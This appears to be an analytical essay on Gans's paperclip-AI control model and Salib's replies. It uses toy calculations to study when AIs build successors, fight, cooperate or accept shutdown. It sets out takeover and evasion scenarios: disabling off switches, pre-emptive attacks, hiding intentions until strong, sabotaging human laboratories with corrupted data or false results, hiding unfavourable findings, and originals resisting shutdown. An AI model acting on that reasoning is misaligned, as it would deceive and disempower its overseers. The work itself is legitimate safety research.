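The AI keeps gaining strength until it is stronger than everyone if each small increase brings in more resources than it uses, and if the AI can supply each step from what it has already taken. The first step must therefore require few or no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually describe the AI as starting by persuading people or trading services with them.

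Suppose resources are spread evenly across people with strengths from 0 to 1, so that *f*(*s*) = 1 and the total is 1, and the AI must spend *c*(*y*) = 0.3*y*² to reach strength *y*. At strength *y*, adding strength brings in resources at a rate of 1 and uses them at a rate of 0.6*y*, which is never more than 0.6. The AI therefore increases its strength to 1, takes everything and spends 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. If it had to spend *y*² instead, it would stop at 0.5, because any more strength would use more resources than it brought in. It would take half of the resources and leave the stronger half of the population alone.

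### Three conditions for a control problem

Gans defines a control problem for any agent that could switch on an AI, whether that agent is a person or another AI. An original has a control problem with its successor if three things are true:

1. The two have different interests, meaning that they don't value every division of resources alike.
2. The successor wants more resources than the original could protect. Gans measures this by adding up what is held by all agents no stronger than the original.
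3. The successor is stronger than the original.

When all three conditions hold, the original loses everything it has. If the second condition fails, the original might not lose everything. Suppose resources are spread evenly and the original has strength 0.4. People weaker than the original then hold 0.4 of the total, so a successor that wanted only 0.25 could get its full 0.25 from them. But nothing in the jungle forces the successor to take from them first.

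Giving the successor a limited goal may not limit its use of resources, either. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips may keep using resources to check its count, because it can never be completely certain that the count is correct.

The original could keep an off switch, but a successor with different interests would have a reason to disable it. Gans discusses a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep the switch because it wants what the person wants and understands that the person sometimes knows something it doesn't. Gans replies that this case never involved a control problem, because the first condition for one isn't met.

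### Why the paperclip AI refuses

Two more assumptions connect the jungle to self-improvement. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals. A2 is that increasing power requires capabilities for accumulating power. Together they imply that, to gain power as quickly as possible, a paperclip AI has to switch on another AI that specializes in accumulating it.

Gans bases A1 on the division of labour, which Charles Babbage extended to mental work in 1832. A paperclip AI could try to do everything itself, but specialists would do each job better and improve faster. One specialist might research how to turn wood products into suitable metal. Another might attack and demolish buildings for their metal, which requires power.

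Proposition 3 states that, under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power specialist unless it is one itself. The proof compares what happens to the paperclip AI in each case:

- The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so the specialist becomes stronger than it by gaining any power at all.
- The specialist's only goal is to have more power. It spends all its resources on that, including any it takes from the paperclip AI.
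- The paperclip AI gets nothing back. Even if the specialist had to hand over whatever it didn't spend on power, nothing would be left to hand over.
- The paperclip AI therefore makes no paperclips if it switches on the specialist and some paperclips if it doesn't, so it doesn't.

For this argument to work, the specialist only has to take what the paperclip AI has, not conquer humanity. Gans adds that an original with some strength of its own would also refuse to build the specialist if gaining power took few enough resources that the specialist could take everything.

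Unlike a power specialist, a research specialist has no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. Research specialists also have the same reason as the paperclip AI not to switch on a power specialist. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI will use research specialists, remain weak and get its metal through voluntary trade.

The last step of the proof assumes without justification that the paperclip AI keeps something if it refuses to build a successor. In the jungle model, an AI with no strength keeps only what no stronger person wants. Gans mentions trade and property rights in his conclusion, but the model contains neither. His result therefore depends on property rights that protect a weak AI from people but not from its own successor. This is an extra assumption, though a possible one, since courts and police can restrain people but might not restrain a much more capable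 AI.

### Strong enough to be useful

Suppose the original has no strength but owns 0.1 units of resources, and people hold another 1 unit. The original can build a successor that would reach strength 1 at the cost used above. That successor would gain 0.7 from people and could also take the original's 0.1. The table shows how many resources would go toward the original's goal.

| Successor's strength | Interests differ | Interests agree |
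|---|---|---|
| No greater than the original's | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

A successor no stronger than the original is safe whatever its goals, but it can't take anything the original couldn't have taken itself, though it might still be useful for research. A stronger successor could bring in eight times what the original has now, but only if the two have the same interests. An original that counts only the paperclips it makes itself has different interests from its successor, even if the successor has a word-for-word copy of its goal.

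By the figures in the table, the original should build the successor if the probability *p* that the successor shares its interests is above one-eighth. Building it is worth 0.8*p* on average, and refusing is worth 0.1. This assumes that the original values twice the resources twice as much. The figures don't support Gans's statement in the blog post that the AI would need to be "100 percent certain" of solving the control problem.

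A more cautious original would want better odds. For example, if the value it placed on resources grew only with their square root, *p* would have to be above about 35%. But a paperclip maximizer is a standard example of an agent that doesn't value additional resources less as it gets more of them. Such an agent would accept even worse odds for a larger gain. Proposition 3 doesn't need this calculation because a power specialist has the wrong goal by definition, which makes *p* zero.

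### Striking first

Salib describes a reason for the two systems to fight that doesn't come directly from the successor's desire for resources. In his example of bending and casting metal, the successor can foresee that the original might try to destroy it, so it has a reason to destroy the original first. If the original realizes this, it has a further reason to attack before the successor does.

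In a similar case in the blog post, Gans imagines a "Terminator AI" whose off switch the paperclip AI controls. If the Terminator AI became more intelligent, it might see the paperclip AI and the switch as a threat. The switch, intended as a precaution, would then put the paperclip AI in danger.

Pre-emptive attacks can't happen in the jungle economy, where a weaker agent can't hurt a stronger one. The successor there has nothing to fear from the original and robs it because it wants the resources. Pre-emption requires an original that would probably lose a fight but could still do serious damage. Even a successor that wanted only 0.25 units, and took them all from other agents, might then destroy the original to prevent it from interfering.

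Attacking first makes sense only if the expected loss from attacking is smaller than the expected loss from waiting. Suppose the successor has 0.8 units of resources and would lose them all if the original attacked it successfully. If it estimates a 50% chance that the original will attack and a 10% chance that an attack would succeed, its expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.04 units. If destroying the original would remove this risk, the successor should do so only if its total loss, including any damage and the loss of whatever work the original does for it, would be below 0.04. If it puts the chance of an attack at 5%, the limit falls to 0.004.

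The argument therefore needs the following assumptions:

- The two systems have different goals, or at least suspect that they do.
- The original can do enough damage to be worth fearing. A successor with backups that the original can't reach could afford to wait.
- Attacking first works better than defending. If a defender usually wins, each can prepare for an attack without starting one.
- Neither can convince the other that it won't attack, for instance through an agreement that both can enforce.

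The third possibility is most plausible when the successor is new. The successor may then run entirely on machines that the original controls, so the original could switch it off. A year later it may have machines of its own. An original that expects trouble therefore has a reason to act early, while a successor that is still getting stronger has a reason to look harmless and wait, perhaps for a long time, before attacking.

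The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a newly superintelligent AI would not want people to create a second one that might compete with it or destroy it. Since the AI doesn't control when people might do this, it might have to act before it is ready.

### Whether improvement requires a second AI

In 2024, Salib praised the unpublished manuscript of Gans's paper but said in a footnote that it depends on two strong assumptions. One is that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in accumulating power. The other is that the AI couldn't solve the alignment problem. He cited a 2017 review of AI safety research for the view that both are highly debatable, and suggested that this may be why the paper didn't start a debate.

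His description of the first assumption is slightly too narrow, since A1 also allows for research specialists. But A1 is a strong assumption in either form. In the earlier part of Gans's model, the AI gains strength without building anything, and it takes over whenever gaining strength takes few enough resources.

The history of language models also counts against A1. Salib points out, in a different argument, that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way. He accepts that narrow systems, such as chess programs, became superhuman at their own tasks without this general progress. But specialization isn't the only way for an AI to improve, and a more capable general system might become better at gaining power without anyone building it for that purpose.

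Gans recognizes the problem. He explains that he based A1 on the idea that an AI becomes a different entity when it learns and improves itself. If an AI could change in this way and still commit its later self to its original goal, the takeover would be possible again. He doesn't claim to know whether an AI could do this, and he recommends that researchers concentrate on the question. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for general readers, Gans (2018) also says that his optimistic result may not hold if AIs can acquire new capabilities directly. If the result does hold, he thinks the greater risk is that a person will deliberately create an AI whose goal is to acquire power.

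### Power as a final goal

Proposition 3 also depends on the successor's goal. The specialist in the paper pursues power for its own sake, whereas the AI in the column rewrites itself, keeps its original goal and pursues power as a sub-goal. These two AIs would behave very differently.

An AI that wants power only to make paperclips stops acquiring it when the next unit would use more resources than it gains. In the example with *c*(*y*) = 0.3*y*², strength above 1 gains nothing because nobody is left to take resources from. A successor that shared the original's goal would therefore stop at 1 and use its remaining resources to make paperclips, while the specialist in the proof would keep using resources to gain power. An original would be right never to switch on an AI whose final goal was power, but this doesn't show that it should refuse to switch on one that wanted power only to make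 paperclips.

Gans considers whether the original could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of supplying the original with resources. He thinks a conflict would remain. Once the specialist had finished its job, it would have no further reason to exist and would have to decide whether to switch itself off. If it thought it might be needed again, it would stay on. If it thought it might need more power, it would keep accumulating power, using resources that the original wanted for making paperclips.

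This reply works only for some goals. Suppose the specialist's goal is to deliver as many resources as possible, and it sees a 1% chance that an unknown rival will take all 0.8 units unless it spends another 0.05 units on strength. The extra strength would save only 0.008 units on average, so the specialist would do better to hand over the 0.05. A specialist that cared only about being sure its job was done might well spend the 0.05, since it would have no other use for it. The difficulty is therefore giving the successor the right goal. Gans and Salib both argue that an AI may be no better at this than people are, but Salib defends the claim at much greater length and doesn't need A1.

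### Coalitions and trade

In a jungle, a successor of strength 1 defeats every weaker agent, however many there are, because they can't combine their strength. If they could, the original and the people whose resources were at risk might together restrain a successor stronger than any one of them. The third condition would then have to compare the successor's strength with the whole coalition's.

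A coalition could also stop the original from building a successor. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses the suggestion that several superintelligences might keep one another in check. It argues that once they had agreed how to divide resources, none would want to divide them again with a newcomer. If the original belonged to such a group, its partners would have reason to oppose even a successor that the original trusted completely.

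Trade matters because taking resources by force usually uses up resources. In the jungle model, an agent that has built up its strength can use it without further loss. Suppose instead that the successor would lose 0.12 units in wrecked machines and reduced production by seizing the original's 0.1 units. It would do better to leave the original alone or buy what it needed. The successor might still attack if it feared the original, but it would no longer profit from the seizure itself.

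### When others can build successors too

Gans's model contains only one AI that might build a successor. If other AIs might also build one, an original that refuses to do so may still lose everything to a successor that one of them builds.

Suppose two AIs with different goals each own 0.1 units, and either can build a successor of strength 1. Whichever successor takes over first ends up with 0.9 units: 0.7 from people and 0.1 from each AI. If both AIs build one, each successor is equally likely to win. The table shows how many units the first AI can expect to have working for its goal.

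| Chance that a successor shares its builder's goal | Neither AI builds | Only the first builds | Only the second builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |

With a 10% chance, each AI should do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is building or refusing, which makes the situation a stag hunt. With a 20% chance, each does better to build regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib draws the same distinction in the race between human developers, and says that stag hunts may be somewhat easier to resolve, though both require difficult cooperation.

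Salib thinks AIs might manage this cooperation better than people do. They might let one another read their code, although the parts that mattered could be hard to interpret, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could partly infer the copy's plans. There might also be very few AIs to coordinate. The first AI able to improve itself would have no other such AI to coordinate with, whereas Salib estimates that several dozen human-run laboratories could make breakthroughs in machine learning.

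Those laboratories would continue to produce more capable AIs even if every existing AI refused to. Salib suggests that the AIs might therefore try to stop them by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results that misled researchers. The AIs would have another motive, because people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. This complicates Gans's conclusion that the existence of a paperclip AI can't make people worse off, because an AI that won't build a stronger rival for fear of losing its resources has the same reason to prevent people from building one.

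## Conflict between two agents with the same final goal

Suppose the original and its successor both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, whoever makes them. Salib notes that anything that advances or sets back one agent's final goal then does the same to the other's. Neither gains by keeping metal that the other would use better, so they lack the reason for rivalry that self-referential goals create. But an agent chooses its instrumental goals partly by its beliefs about what works, so if the two have different beliefs, they may choose different instrumental goals.

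### A disagreement about casting

The two agents have 100 units of metal. Bending makes two paperclips per unit for certain. Casting either works for all the metal and makes four per unit, or fails and makes none. The original thinks casting has a 30% chance of working, and the successor thinks it has an 80% chance. Casting is the better choice for any agent that puts the chance above 50%, so the original would bend all the metal and the successor would cast it all.

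| Who controls the metal | Paperclips the original expects | Paperclips the successor expects |
|---|---|---|
| The original, which bends it | 200 | 200 |
| The successor, which casts it | 120 | 320 |

The original would therefore give up to 80 paperclips to keep control. It would rather lose 39 units of metal in a fight and bend the other 61 into paperclips than hand over all 100. The successor would give up to 120, by its own estimate, to take control. Each could be certain that the other wanted only paperclips and still think a fight was worthwhile.

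People in firms have the same problem. In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (2010), Eric Van den Steen studied people who disagree about what to do because they have different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. They value control because they believe their own decisions are better, and the more they disagree, the more they value it. If the original gave casting only a 10% chance, it would expect 40 paperclips from the successor, and control would be worth 160 paperclips to it.

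The agents could settle this dispute with a small trial. If they cast one unit first, they will both know whether to cast or bend the other 99. The original expects 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 198 = 258.6 paperclips from this plan, and the successor expects 359.6. Each agent expects more from the trial than from having full control without one. A serious conflict can therefore arise only over a question that a small trial can't answer, perhaps because the furnace has to melt all the metal at once.

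Many trials give only partial evidence. Suppose a trial uses no metal but is right only 75% of the time. A favourable result would raise the original's probability from 30% to 56%, enough for it to choose casting. An unfavourable result would lower the successor's from 80% to 57%, so the successor would still want to cast.

Both agents might welcome such a trial anyway. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two agents have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to move the other's belief closer to its own prior on average. Here the original expects the trial to lower the successor's probability to about 71%, and the successor expects it to raise the original's to about 41%.

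If the successor runs the trial alone, however, it has a reason to report a favourable result and hide an unfavourable one. An unfavourable result would lower the original's probability to 12.5%, making it resist harder, while the successor would still favour casting. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser and a decision maker and find that a difference of opinion leads the adviser to disclose information strategically, even when the two have the same preferences. An original that understood this would treat silence after a trial as a sign that the result was unfavourable.

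### When the disagreement should disappear

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

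The proof starts with the set of possibilities consistent with everything that is common knowledge between the original and the successor. The original's private information narrows this set down to one of several smaller ones. The original must give casting a 30% probability in every smaller set, because that figure is common knowledge. Averaging over the smaller sets shows that the shared prior also gives casting a 30% chance across the whole set. The same reasoning about the successor gives 80%. A single prior can't give both figures, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

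Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that might be weighted in any way. Two people each watch one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimates to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other watched, one exchange may not be enough, because two-thirds could come from one head in one toss or from three heads in four. They then have to revise their estimates and share them again.

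*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis with showing in 1982 that agents who keep exchanging their probabilities reach agreement in a limited number of steps. The limit depends on how many different things each agent could have learned.

Two agents can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states of the world, which could be four kinds of ore, A, B, C and D. Suppose casting works only with A and D, and the ore is A. The original's test distinguishes A or B from C or D, so the original knows the ore is A or B and gives casting a one-half chance of working. The successor's test distinguishes only D from the rest, so the successor knows the ore is A, B or C and gives casting a one-third chance.

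Each agent can work out the other's figure, yet they still disagree. The successor can't rule out that the ore is C. If it were, the original would think the ore might be D and wouldn't know the successor's figure. If the original announced that it knew the successor's figure, the successor could rule out C and would also move to one-half.

Perfect common knowledge is unrealistic, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that substantial disagreement about an event is still impossible under a weakened form of it. The shared prior is a more doubtful assumption, and much of the criticism of the theorem has focused on it, according to *The Complexity of Agreement*. That paper responds by asking what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If they differ because of different experiences, the two people once had the same prior and have since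 seen different evidence.

This reply works for a successor that began as a copy of the original and then trained on more data. It works less well if the successor has a different architecture, because two networks can draw different conclusions from the same data, and no observation would then explain the difference.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Hanson and Cowen, 2007) attributes much human disagreement to random influences on belief and to each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. An original agent that built its successor to reason better than itself has little justification for such a prior belief about the successor.

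### Evidence that the original can't follow

Aumann noted that even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating probabilities. His theorem assumes there are no such errors. Suppose the successor's figure of 80% comes from a simulation that the original would need 1,000 years to check. The original can then use the successor's report of 80% as evidence, but not the simulation itself.

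The original can defer to the successor without understanding its reasoning. Let *r* be the original's probability that the successor's figure of 80% is honest and well founded, and suppose the original would otherwise keep its own estimate of 30%. Its probability that casting works is then 0.8*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), which is above 50% if *r* is above 0.4. So the original should let the successor cast the metal even if it thinks the successor's report is slightly more likely to be worthless than sound.

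A good forecasting record could justify that much trust in the successor's judgement, but it wouldn't show what the successor wanted. A successor that had learned to value casting for its own sake would also report 80%, whatever it believed, and it could forecast accurately for years before lying about something important. The less the original understands of the successor's evidence, the harder it is to tell an honest disagreement about methods from a difference in goals. This limits Aumann's theorem in practice, because the theorem applies only if the two agents can believe each other's reports.

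### Accepting shutdown

An agent with an impartial goal has a reason to stay in operation only while doing so leads to more paperclips. Suppose the original's servers use electricity that could process 10 units of metal. The original would make 20 paperclips with that electricity, and both agents agree that the successor would make 30. If the original were certain that the successor would use the electricity to make paperclips, it should accept being switched off. If it gave this a probability of *p* and expected no paperclips otherwise, it should accept when 30*p* is greater than 20, which means *p* is above two-thirds. An original that counted only its own paperclips would refuse at any probability.

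Salib, in his footnote on obsolescence, thinks a creator might gladly accept this kind of replacement. The casting dispute suggests that the creator would also have to trust the successor's judgement. An original that was certain of the successor's goal, but gave casting a 30% chance of working, would expect 120 paperclips if it shut down and 200 if it stayed in charge of the metal. A builder might therefore give its successor the right goal and still have a reason to resist being switched off by it.

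By the same reasoning, the successor should agree to be switched off if it thinks the original would make more paperclips with the successor's electricity. In the casting dispute, each agent thinks it should be the one to stay.

Shutting down is also a larger concession than lending the successor some metal, because an original that has shut down can't change its mind if the first castings fail. Two agents that disagree about casting might therefore agree to transfer the metal in stages and decide about shutdown after they see some results.

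### A merged policy

The agents could give control to a machine that acts for both instead of fighting over it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch worked out what such a machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

A natural design for a machine that serves several parties is to maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that this design fails when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and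 to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This policy is in effect a bet about the colour, and no machine with fixed weights can follow it.

After the machine has observed *o*, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[U₂ | *o*, *a*].

The starting weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂. E₁[U₁ | *o*, *a*] is the utility the first party expects by its own beliefs, and P₁(*o*) is the probability that party assigned in advance to what the machine observed. (The full version also accounts for the machine's earlier actions.) So the machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the party that better predicted the machine's observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change.

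Because the original and the successor want the same thing, shifting the weights amounts to learning whose beliefs are better. Suppose the weights start equal and the machine can run the trial that is right 75% of the time. The original had given a favourable result a 40% chance, and the successor had given it 65%. If the result is favourable, the original's weight falls to 38% and the machine casts the metal. If it is unfavourable, the original's weight rises to 63% and the machine bends the metal. The original expects 210 paperclips from this arrangement, and the successor expects 310.

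The original does better than the 200 paperclips it expected from bending everything, but the successor expects 320 if it takes control and casts everything. A successor that would lose fewer than 10 paperclips by seizing the metal would therefore reject the arrangement. Critch's result leaves out what each party could get without an agreement, and he lists this among its limits. A stronger successor can demand more weight at the start. If the original's weight began at one-twentieth, the machine would cast the metal after either result, and the original would expect only 120 paperclips, the same as if the successor had taken control.

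The more capable agent can also gain influence after the agreement. Suppose the successor gives each of the machine's observations a probability of 60% and the original gives each 50%. After 20 observations, the original's weight has fallen from one-half to about 2.5%. If both agents want paperclips, the original loses nothing it values, because the machine now relies mostly on the better forecaster. If the successor secretly wants something else, the original has agreed to a procedure that shifts influence to an agent with a different goal.

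Critch assumes that the two parties have common knowledge of the machine's policy and of each other's beliefs, but still disagree. A less capable original might be unable to verify the policy. It might also prefer seeing the successor's evidence to betting against it. Critch suggests that a party could give up some weight in exchange for information. He leaves open how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating how well they would do on their own.

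### Commitments that depend on the other's code

The agents could instead divide the metal equally, if each could be sure that the other wouldn't try to take it all. Suppose that if only one tries, it gets all the metal and none is destroyed, but if both try, the fight destroys 20 units and leaves each with 40. Each cell of the table gives the total number of paperclips the original expects, followed by the total the successor expects.

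| | Successor shares | Successor seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 160, 260 | 120, 320 |
| Original seizes | 200, 200 | 128, 208 |

Each agent does better by seizing, whatever the other does, yet both expect more paperclips if both share than if both seize. They have exactly the same final goal, and they face this prisoner's dilemma only because they disagree about which of them should fill which role.

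Computer programs may be able to escape the dilemma by reading each other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action, and neither could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative program shares if the other program is identical to it and seizes otherwise. If both agents submit this program, they share, and an agent that submits anything else loses the other's cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea back to work from the 1980s.

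That program would reject another that behaved identically but had one extra space in its code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will share with it. It shares if it finds one and seizes if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can seize while DupocBot shares.

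Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from proving in general that its own reasoning is sound, lets two DupocBots cooperate even though each waits for a proof about the other. Let X be the statement that both programs share. Because each program shares once it finds a proof that the other will, a short enough proof of X would make X true, and this can be proved from their code. By a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, X then has a proof, both programs find it, and both share.

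The original might still be unable to find the proof if the successor's program is long and complicated. The successor could supply the proof, so that the original only has to check it. Another approach is for the programs to run each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program to see what it does. If ε is 5%, a chain of such simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. But an original can't simulate a successor that needs far more computing power than it has. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret the other program's code approximately, without formal proofs, but a more capable successor might write code that the original would misunderstand.

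Duclaux and colleagues study games played by programs that have only partial information about each other. They show that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the ordinary game. Here, that means both agents seize. In their experiments with eight programs, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information the programs could get about each other.

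The theorem covers the case where both players are opaque, but the argument also works if only the successor is. An original that can't distinguish a sharing successor from a seizing one will act the same way towards both, so the successor does better to seize. The original can foresee this and does better to seize too. Letting the successor read the original's code doesn't help, because the original still can't check the successor's promise. Testing the successor's program on sample cases doesn't help either if it can recognize the real case. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to AI systems that can tell when people are evaluating them.

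Even when both programs are transparent, the original may get little from the agreement. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes the outcomes of program equilibria as the individually rational ones, in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. Many agreements would satisfy this condition, and the theory doesn't single out the equal split. In the table, the original can guarantee 128 paperclips by seizing. If the successor could overpower it without damage, that guarantee would fall to 120. But an original with an impartial goal has a higher minimum than one whose successor has a different goal, because it still expects 120 paperclips if it loses everything.

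The successor could make its promise easier to check by writing it into a small program that controls only the furnace and that the original can read in full. The original would then have to verify that this program actually controlled the furnace and that the successor had no other way to reach the metal.

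## What keeping the original running gains and costs

An original that can't verify its successor's promises can stay in operation and compare the successor's behaviour with its own goal, object when the two differ, and try to restore the earlier state. However, running the original takes electricity and chips that a trustworthy successor would use better.

### Who decides to restore a backup

When a commenter proposed that an AI improve itself in small steps and keep backups, Salib replied that an AI whose goal had changed wouldn't want to restore its old goal. Suppose the paperclip AI retrains itself and ends up wanting thumbtacks instead. It still has the backup, but it wouldn't want to load it because that would mean fewer thumbtacks.

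This is a good answer to the proposal as the commenter made it, because the changed AI is the only agent left to decide whether to restore the old state. Replacement has the same weakness, because the successor takes over everything, including the backup. In coexistence, the original decides, and it would restore the old state if it could because it still wants paperclips. But the successor has just as much reason to keep its own goal, and it is more capable than the original.

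Something other than the original could control the backup. The paperclip AI might program a separate computer to reload its old weights after 24 hours unless the new version passes a test. The new version would then have a day to disable the computer or work out how to pass, so this is safest when the new version isn't much more capable than the old one. The AI would need to save its weights, because retraining from the training data backups the commenter mentioned could produce a different learned goal.

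Keeping an unchanged original also helps detect gradual drift. Suppose each version's goal is a 99% match with the previous version's, these losses compound, and the test comparing goals can't detect a difference smaller than 3%. If each version checks only the next one, every version passes, and after 50 steps the match with the first goal has fallen to about 60%. If the original compares every version with itself, it detects the drift at the fourth step. However, the test has to keep working as the versions improve, and a much more capable version might be able to predict which answers would pass.

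### Copies that last for one task

An AI could also work with exact copies of itself, deleting each copy once its task is done. The copies could look for a more permanent solution to the alignment problem. The commenter who proposed this accepted that some risk would remain, but expected an AI to take that risk if it faced competition or feared that people would detect it and shut it down.

An original that keeps running alongside copies of itself is as capable as any one of them, so it can follow what a copy is doing and has a reasonable chance of stopping it. It also gains research time, since 1,000 copies that each run for a week do about 19 years of work in total.

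However, the copies together may be much more capable than the original. Salib warns in a footnote that if people ran millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, they could together amount to a superintelligence. An original that did this with its own copies would face the same problem. Deleting the copies limits how long the group lasts, but it also discards what they have learned. If they leave notes for the next batch, the notes could change how later copies behave, even though every copy starts with the same weights.

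Copies of a language model may also differ from one another more than the original expects. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* is a forum post about AIs that want to keep their goals while they improve. One commenter on the post pointed out that copying a model doesn't guarantee that the character it plays will stay the same. The commenter thought it would be dangerous for such a system to run many copies of itself before it knew that their conversations would converge on something useful.

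The original could also use copies as test subjects. One reader of Salib's argument, imagining they could copy themselves, would test improvements on the copies and check for damage to the copies' values. The reader would release an improved copy only if the danger of an undetected flaw was smaller than the danger of being destroyed or losing all power. Until then, the reader would keep it confined, which is easier with a slightly improved copy than with a greatly improved one. Releasing the copy carries the same kind of risk as building a successor, but the original would have better evidence about how large the risk is.

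### What each option is worth

Suppose the original wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, and can make 100 by staying as it is. A successor with the same goal would make 300 using all the available resources, and one without it would make none. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares the goal, the original replacing itself would produce an average of 300*p* paperclips.

In coexistence, the original uses resources that a good successor could have turned into 10 more paperclips, so the total is 290 if the successor shares the goal. If it doesn't, the original stops it with probability *r* and makes 80 paperclips from what is left. If the original fails to stop it, there are no paperclips. Coexistence is therefore worth

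290*p* + 80*r*(1 − *p*).

This is more than 300*p* when 80*r*(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p*. The first quantity is what the original expects to save from a bad successor, and the second is what it expects to waste by running beside a good one. Rearranging gives

*r* > *p*/(8(1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 0.5, coexistence beats replacement when *r*, the original's chance of stopping a bad successor, is above 0.125. If *p* is 0.9, *r* would have to be above 1.125, which is impossible for a probability, so the original should let the successor replace it. When *p* is above eight-ninths (about 0.89), the original would do better to shut down and free its resources, even if it were certain to stop a bad successor.

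| Chance that the successor shares the goal | Staying as it is | Replacement | Coexistence, *r* = 0.5 | Coexistence, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 64 |
| 30% | 100 | 90 | 115 | 93 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 165 | 149 |
| 90% | 100 | 270 | 265 | 262 |

Coexistence has its largest advantage over the other options when the original has real but not overwhelming doubts about the successor. If the original has an even chance of stopping a bad successor, its best choice is to build a successor and keep running when *p* is between 24% and 80%. Above 80%, replacement is worth more. If the original couldn't keep running, building a successor wouldn't be worth the risk until *p* passed one-third. If *r* is below one-sixteenth, the original does better either to stay as it is or to be replaced, whatever the value of *p*.

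*r* is likely to be that low if the successor is far more capable than the original. To stop a successor, the original has to notice the problem in time and then win. Against a slightly more capable successor, it might have an 80% chance of noticing and a 75% chance of winning once it had noticed, which would make *r* 0.6. A far more capable successor could behave well until it had machines of its own, predict how the original would react, and store copies of itself out of reach. If the original's chances of noticing and winning fell to 30% and 20%, *r* would be 0.06. Keeping the original running might also give the successor a reason to attack first, which would lower *r* further.

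Running the original also sacrifices more paperclips when the gap is wider. If the successor could make 3,000 paperclips instead of 300, it could use the original's electricity and chips to make 100 instead of 10. At a *p* of 0.5, coexistence would then beat replacement only if *r* were above 1.25, so it wouldn't be worth keeping the original as a guard.

Keeping the original running therefore offers the most protection when the successor is only slightly more capable, as it would be if the original made improvements in small steps. After many steps, though, the newest version could still be far more capable than the original. Each version might keep running to monitor the next, but every extra version uses resources, and a version whose own goal has drifted isn't a reliable monitor.

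The original can also mistakenly stop a successor that shares its goal, and if it does this too often, it can lose more paperclips than it saves. It might stop the successor because they disagree about whether casting works better than bending. Suppose it stops one good successor in ten, and ends up with 80 paperclips each time instead of 290. At a *p* of 0.5, *r* would then have to be above about 39%, instead of 12.5%, for coexistence to beat replacement.

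### Waiting until alignment is solved

The original could instead stay as it is until it knows how to build a successor with the right goal. Salib argues that an AI's willingness to wait depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognize the risk in doing so, and align the improved AI. To recognize the risk, an AI has to understand that it is an agent with particular goals and that a more capable AI might have different ones.

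The three capabilities can emerge in six orders. The last column gives Salib's first estimate of the danger to people, before he considers how likely each order is.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it recognizes the risk, then waits until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| 2. Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself as far as possible without a pause | High |
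| 3. Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| 4. Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can both align and improve an AI | Low |
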